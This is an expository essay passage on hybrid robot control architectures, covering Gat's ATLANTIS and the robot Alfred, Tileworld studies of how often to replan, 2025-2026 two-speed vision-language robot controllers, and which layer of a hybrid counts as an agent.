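Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle. The pattern for stepping aside fails because there is no room, so each robot's lowest layer passes the problem to the middle layer for planning. If there is no other route, the middle layers pass it to the highest layers, which negotiate and perhaps agree that the robot nearer the end of the aisle will back out. The middle layers turn the agreement into a series of behaviour patterns, and the lowest layers carry them out.

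This strict order makes the system easier to design, but the layers can't all work on a problem at once. Müller concedes that running them concurrently would be useful but says it would require sophisticated coordination. The order also means that a robot in a wide aisle may go for hours without planning.

### Sorting layers by memory

Around 1990, several groups arrived at another three-layer design. Gat's version, ATLANTIS, has a controller, a sequencer and a deliberator. The controller runs fast feedback loops, such as one for following a wall. The sequencer selects which loop to run and responds when something goes wrong. The deliberator handles slow tasks, such as planning a path.

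Gat explains the division between layers by what each one stores. Stored information causes trouble when it no longer matches the world. The world may change while a planner is working, and a program that has reached step four of a plan assumes that the first three steps succeeded. One consequence is "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button. A robot that stores nothing avoids this problem but depends on its current sensor readings. Sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the robot may drive into a wall that it detected a moment earlier.

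The solution was to give each layer a different kind of memory. The examples in the table come from Alfred, a robot that Gat describes in detail.

| Layer | What it stores | Example from Alfred |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Nothing, or something that soon expires | Slowing down near obstacles |
| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Which doors the robot has tried |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | A path through a maze |

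Each of these layers deals with an obstacle only if the layers below it can't. Alfred's controller slows the robot when something is in an outer zone in front of it and stops it when something is in an inner zone. If the obstacle is only on the left, the controller turns the robot right, and if it is only on the right, the controller turns the robot left. If the obstacle is straight ahead, the controller doesn't turn the robot at all, because the current readings don't indicate which way to go. It leaves that choice to a routine that turns the robot one way and then the other, through wider and wider angles, until it can move forward.

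Alfred took part in a robot contest in 1993. In one event it had to leave a furnished office by a door that might be in any of three places, and then cross an area full of boxes. It tried the three places in turn and came second without any planning. In the other event it had a map of a maze but no information about where in the maze it was. It followed the walls and recorded its turns, while the deliberator compared them with the map until only one location fitted. It then planned its way to the possible locations of a coffeepot and delivered the pot to its destination, though a person had to tell it when it was near a coffeepot because it couldn't detect one. No other robot completed that event.

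The sorting is looser in practice than in the table. Comparing past turns with a map belongs to the deliberator only because it requires a search, since it doesn't predict the future. The controller remembers a collision for a few seconds and stores the last reliable distance when it follows a wall, so it is only roughly a purely reactive system in the strict sense. The sequencer is reactive in a looser sense, since it has memory but doesn't look ahead. Only the deliberator does the work that defines a deliberative agent.

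3T is a similar architecture to ATLANTIS but differs in which layer has control. In 3T, the planner normally produces plans for the sequencer to carry out. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer starts the planner when it requires a result and can run without it the rest of the time.

### How often to reconsider a plan

Whichever layer is in charge, a machine that plans must eventually stop planning and act, and must sometimes stop acting to plan again. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world to study this trade-off, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A simulated robot on a grid scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while holes and obstacles appear and disappear unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to deliberate would depend largely on the environment.

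David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 in a simplified Tileworld, where the robot only had to reach the holes. They compared "bold" robots, which finished their current plan before considering another, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered after every step, and with robots in between. They also varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones kept stopping to review plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, bold robots lost their advantage because they kept walking towards holes that had disappeared. Caution became less effective as planning took longer.

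A simple calculation, separate from their experiments, shows why the best rate depends on the world. Suppose a robot reconsiders every *k* steps, and each reconsideration takes as long as one step. Its target disappears on average once every *L* steps, and the robot finds out only when it next reconsiders, on average *k*/2 steps later. For every 100 steps it takes, the time it wastes is then about

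100/*k* + 50*k*/*L*

The first term is the time spent reconsidering, and the second is the time spent walking towards nothing.

| Steps between reconsiderations | Waste if targets last 200 steps | Waste if targets last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 25 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 42.5 |

The waste is smallest when *k* = √(2*L*), which is 20 steps in the slower world and 10 in the faster one. If the world changes four times as fast, the robot should reconsider twice as often.

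A purely reactive system chooses afresh at every step, like the most cautious robot, but this takes it little time because it only looks up an answer. If reconsidering took no time, choosing afresh at every step would always be best. The advantage of committing to a plan therefore comes from the time planning takes. This advantage doesn't support the idea that commitment is part of what makes something an agent, since a designer would choose more or less commitment depending on how long a hole lasts.

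### Whether hybrids are ad hoc

The most common complaint about hybrids is that nobody has a principled account of how the parts should fit together. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that combining deliberative and reactive subsystems cleanly in a well-motivated framework was still an open problem. They noted that people seem to manage it fairly easily, but it wasn't clear that the existing hybrids could. Gat admits that the guidelines for three-layer designs come from experience with robots and not from basic theory.

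Gat defends the design by arguing that useful robot programs happen to fall into three classes. Some are fast and store almost nothing, some store a lot but don't search, and some search and are slow. Several groups reached the same design more or less independently, which suggests that it wasn't just one person's taste. Kortenkamp, Huber and Wasson report in *Integrating a behavior-based approach to active stereo vision with an intelligent control* that Peter Bonasso devised his version without knowing of the similar work by James Firby. However, Gat's sequencer was based on Firby's system, and Bonasso's group later adopted that system too.

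Horst Hendriks-Jansen made a harsher criticism in 1996, when he argued that adding reactive choice points to a planner doesn't fix its faults. He argued that the machine still has to plan for every contingency, and that its planner still needs a world already divided into objects and properties, which sensors don't provide. Bryson replies in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* that he based this judgement mostly on work from before 1990. By the time she wrote, people were using PRS extensively for aircraft maintenance and defence simulations, and 3T had controlled robots ranging from academic machines to arms for handling hazardous substances.

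Bryson also answers Pattie Maes's claim that a central hierarchy for choosing actions makes a machine too slow to react. Toby Tyrrell tested this with a simulated animal that had to eat, keep warm, avoid predators, sleep at home and mate. All the hierarchical designs he tried did substantially better than Maes's network, which had no hierarchy and tended to dither between activities. This is good evidence against Maes's claim, at least in that simulated world. But it supports hierarchy more than planning, because an animal can rank hunger below escape without planning.

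Her broader argument is that researchers keep what works, so features that recur across traditions are probably useful. But she acknowledges that a useless feature can spread because it is part of a popular system. In her survey, she also doubts that putting the planner in charge has proved right, prefers the arrangement in ATLANTIS, and mentions that several 3T projects used only the lower two layers.

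Hybrids also have difficulty with behaviour that nobody programmed explicitly. Brooks's toy cars followed things at a distance because two layers happened to balance. Bryson points out that a planner can't call on an effect like this because the system has no name for it. A planner can use an implicit goal only if it has an explicit label, such as FOLLOW, but the cars followed things without one.

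### Two-speed robots since 2025

In 2025 several companies presented robot controllers that again had a slow part and a fast part, but both parts were trained rather than written by hand. The slow part is a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text. The fast part is a smaller network that moves the robot.

Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes a controller for a humanoid robot's upper body that has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part, with 7 billion parameters, converts camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into a list of numbers 7 to 9 times a second. The fast part, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with its own view of the scene and the position of the robot's joints, and produces commands 200 times a second. If someone moves a cup while the robot is reaching for it, the fast part can begin to correct the movement before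 the next list arrives.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) reports that one of its two parts runs 10 times a second and the other 120 times, which gives 12 commands for each update from the slower part. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the large model runs on remote computers and a small decoder runs on the robot. About a quarter of a second passes between an observation and the actions based on it, but the model produces actions in batches, so the robot still receives 50 commands a second.

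Two later systems look even more like the designs of the 1990s. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds a reasoning model that breaks a long task into steps and passes them to the motor model as instructions in ordinary language. Figure's *Helix 02* (2026) adds a third network below the other two. This network runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact.

The list of numbers in Helix is a representation in the thin sense. It isn't obviously a symbolic one, since nobody designed it to have parts that the system can rearrange, and it isn't a list of future steps. The instructions in Gemini Robotics 1.5 are sentences that together form a plan in the traditional sense. Someone who thinks agency requires a symbolic plan would have to treat these two robots differently, even if they cleared the same table in the same way. Their design alone may not be enough to tell which of them plans,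 since researchers found plans in the internal activity of the Sokoban network described earlier, which was designed without a planner.

### Which part is the agent

The view that planning makes something an agent fits some hybrid architectures better than others. On this view, the agent in a hybrid should be the planner, and the rest of the machine its instrument. That describes 3T reasonably well, but not ATLANTIS, where the planner runs only when the sequencer calls it. The view is also awkward for Alfred, which would have been an agent in only one event of its contest, because it escaped from the office without planning and then planned its way through the maze.

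One could reply that Alfred was an agent in both events because it had the ability to plan in both, just as people are still agents when they act out of habit. But if Gat had deleted the deliberator before the first event, the robot would have tried the same doors in the same order. The reply therefore implies that whether the robot's movements were the actions of an agent depends on the deliberator, which had no effect on them.

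The reactive layer isn't a better candidate. Alfred's controller could steer round a box, but the sequencer determined which door the robot headed for. Ferguson describes each layer as an approximate machine that deals with only part of the task, and attributes any intelligence in the vehicle to the combination of layers. He calls the whole vehicle an agent, meaning a goal-directed process that can interact robustly and flexibly with its environment. He doesn't mention a plan or a model in that definition, although planning is prominent in his design.

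Other researchers also call parts of a system agents. Kortenkamp and colleagues used the 3T architecture to build a robot that uses two cameras to follow people. Its vision system searches for surfaces inside a small region of space, and simple behaviours keep that region on the moving person. Kortenkamp and colleagues describe each such region as a virtual agent with its own perceptual goals, although it belongs to the lowest layer and does no planning.

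The loop of percept and action in a hybrid architecture can be drawn in more than one place, so a single layer and the whole robot may both count as agents. In an example from the textbook chapter *Hierarchical Control*, the middle layer of a robot heads for a target and turns left when something blocks the way. It receives the robot's position, direction and whisker sensor state from the layer below, and sends steering commands back. The lower layer and the wheels are therefore part of the middle layer's environment. By a broad definition, such as Russell and Norvig's, the middle layer, the robot and perhaps a team of robots can all be agents at once, but none of them is an agent by an account that requires a system to maintain itself.

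A successful hybrid is evidence that planning is useful. Alfred couldn't have found its way through the maze as it did without a map and a search. But a robot that can't do such a task may still be a limited agent, so Alfred's success doesn't show that agency requires planning.

The effects of a layer failing count slightly against the claim. Ferguson designed his vehicles so that if a higher layer stops working, the lower ones still provide some competence. A vehicle without its planning layer can still avoid obstacles, but a planner that can't carry out its plans can't move anything. This doesn't show that every agent needs a reactive layer. Gat notes that the controller itself could contain a planner if the world changed slowly enough or planners were fast enough. A separate fast layer is needed because the surroundings change faster than planners can respond.

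Gat complains that researchers spent a lot of effort defending two extreme positions, that planning is enough for intelligent behaviour and that it is unnecessary. He points out that showing planning isn't enough doesn't show that robots can do without it. Hybrids settled that engineering dispute fairly well, but they can't settle whether an agent needs a planner, a model and an explicit goal, which can only be tested with a machine that lacks them. A complete hybrid has all three, so it meets the criteria of even those who deny that Allen is an agent.
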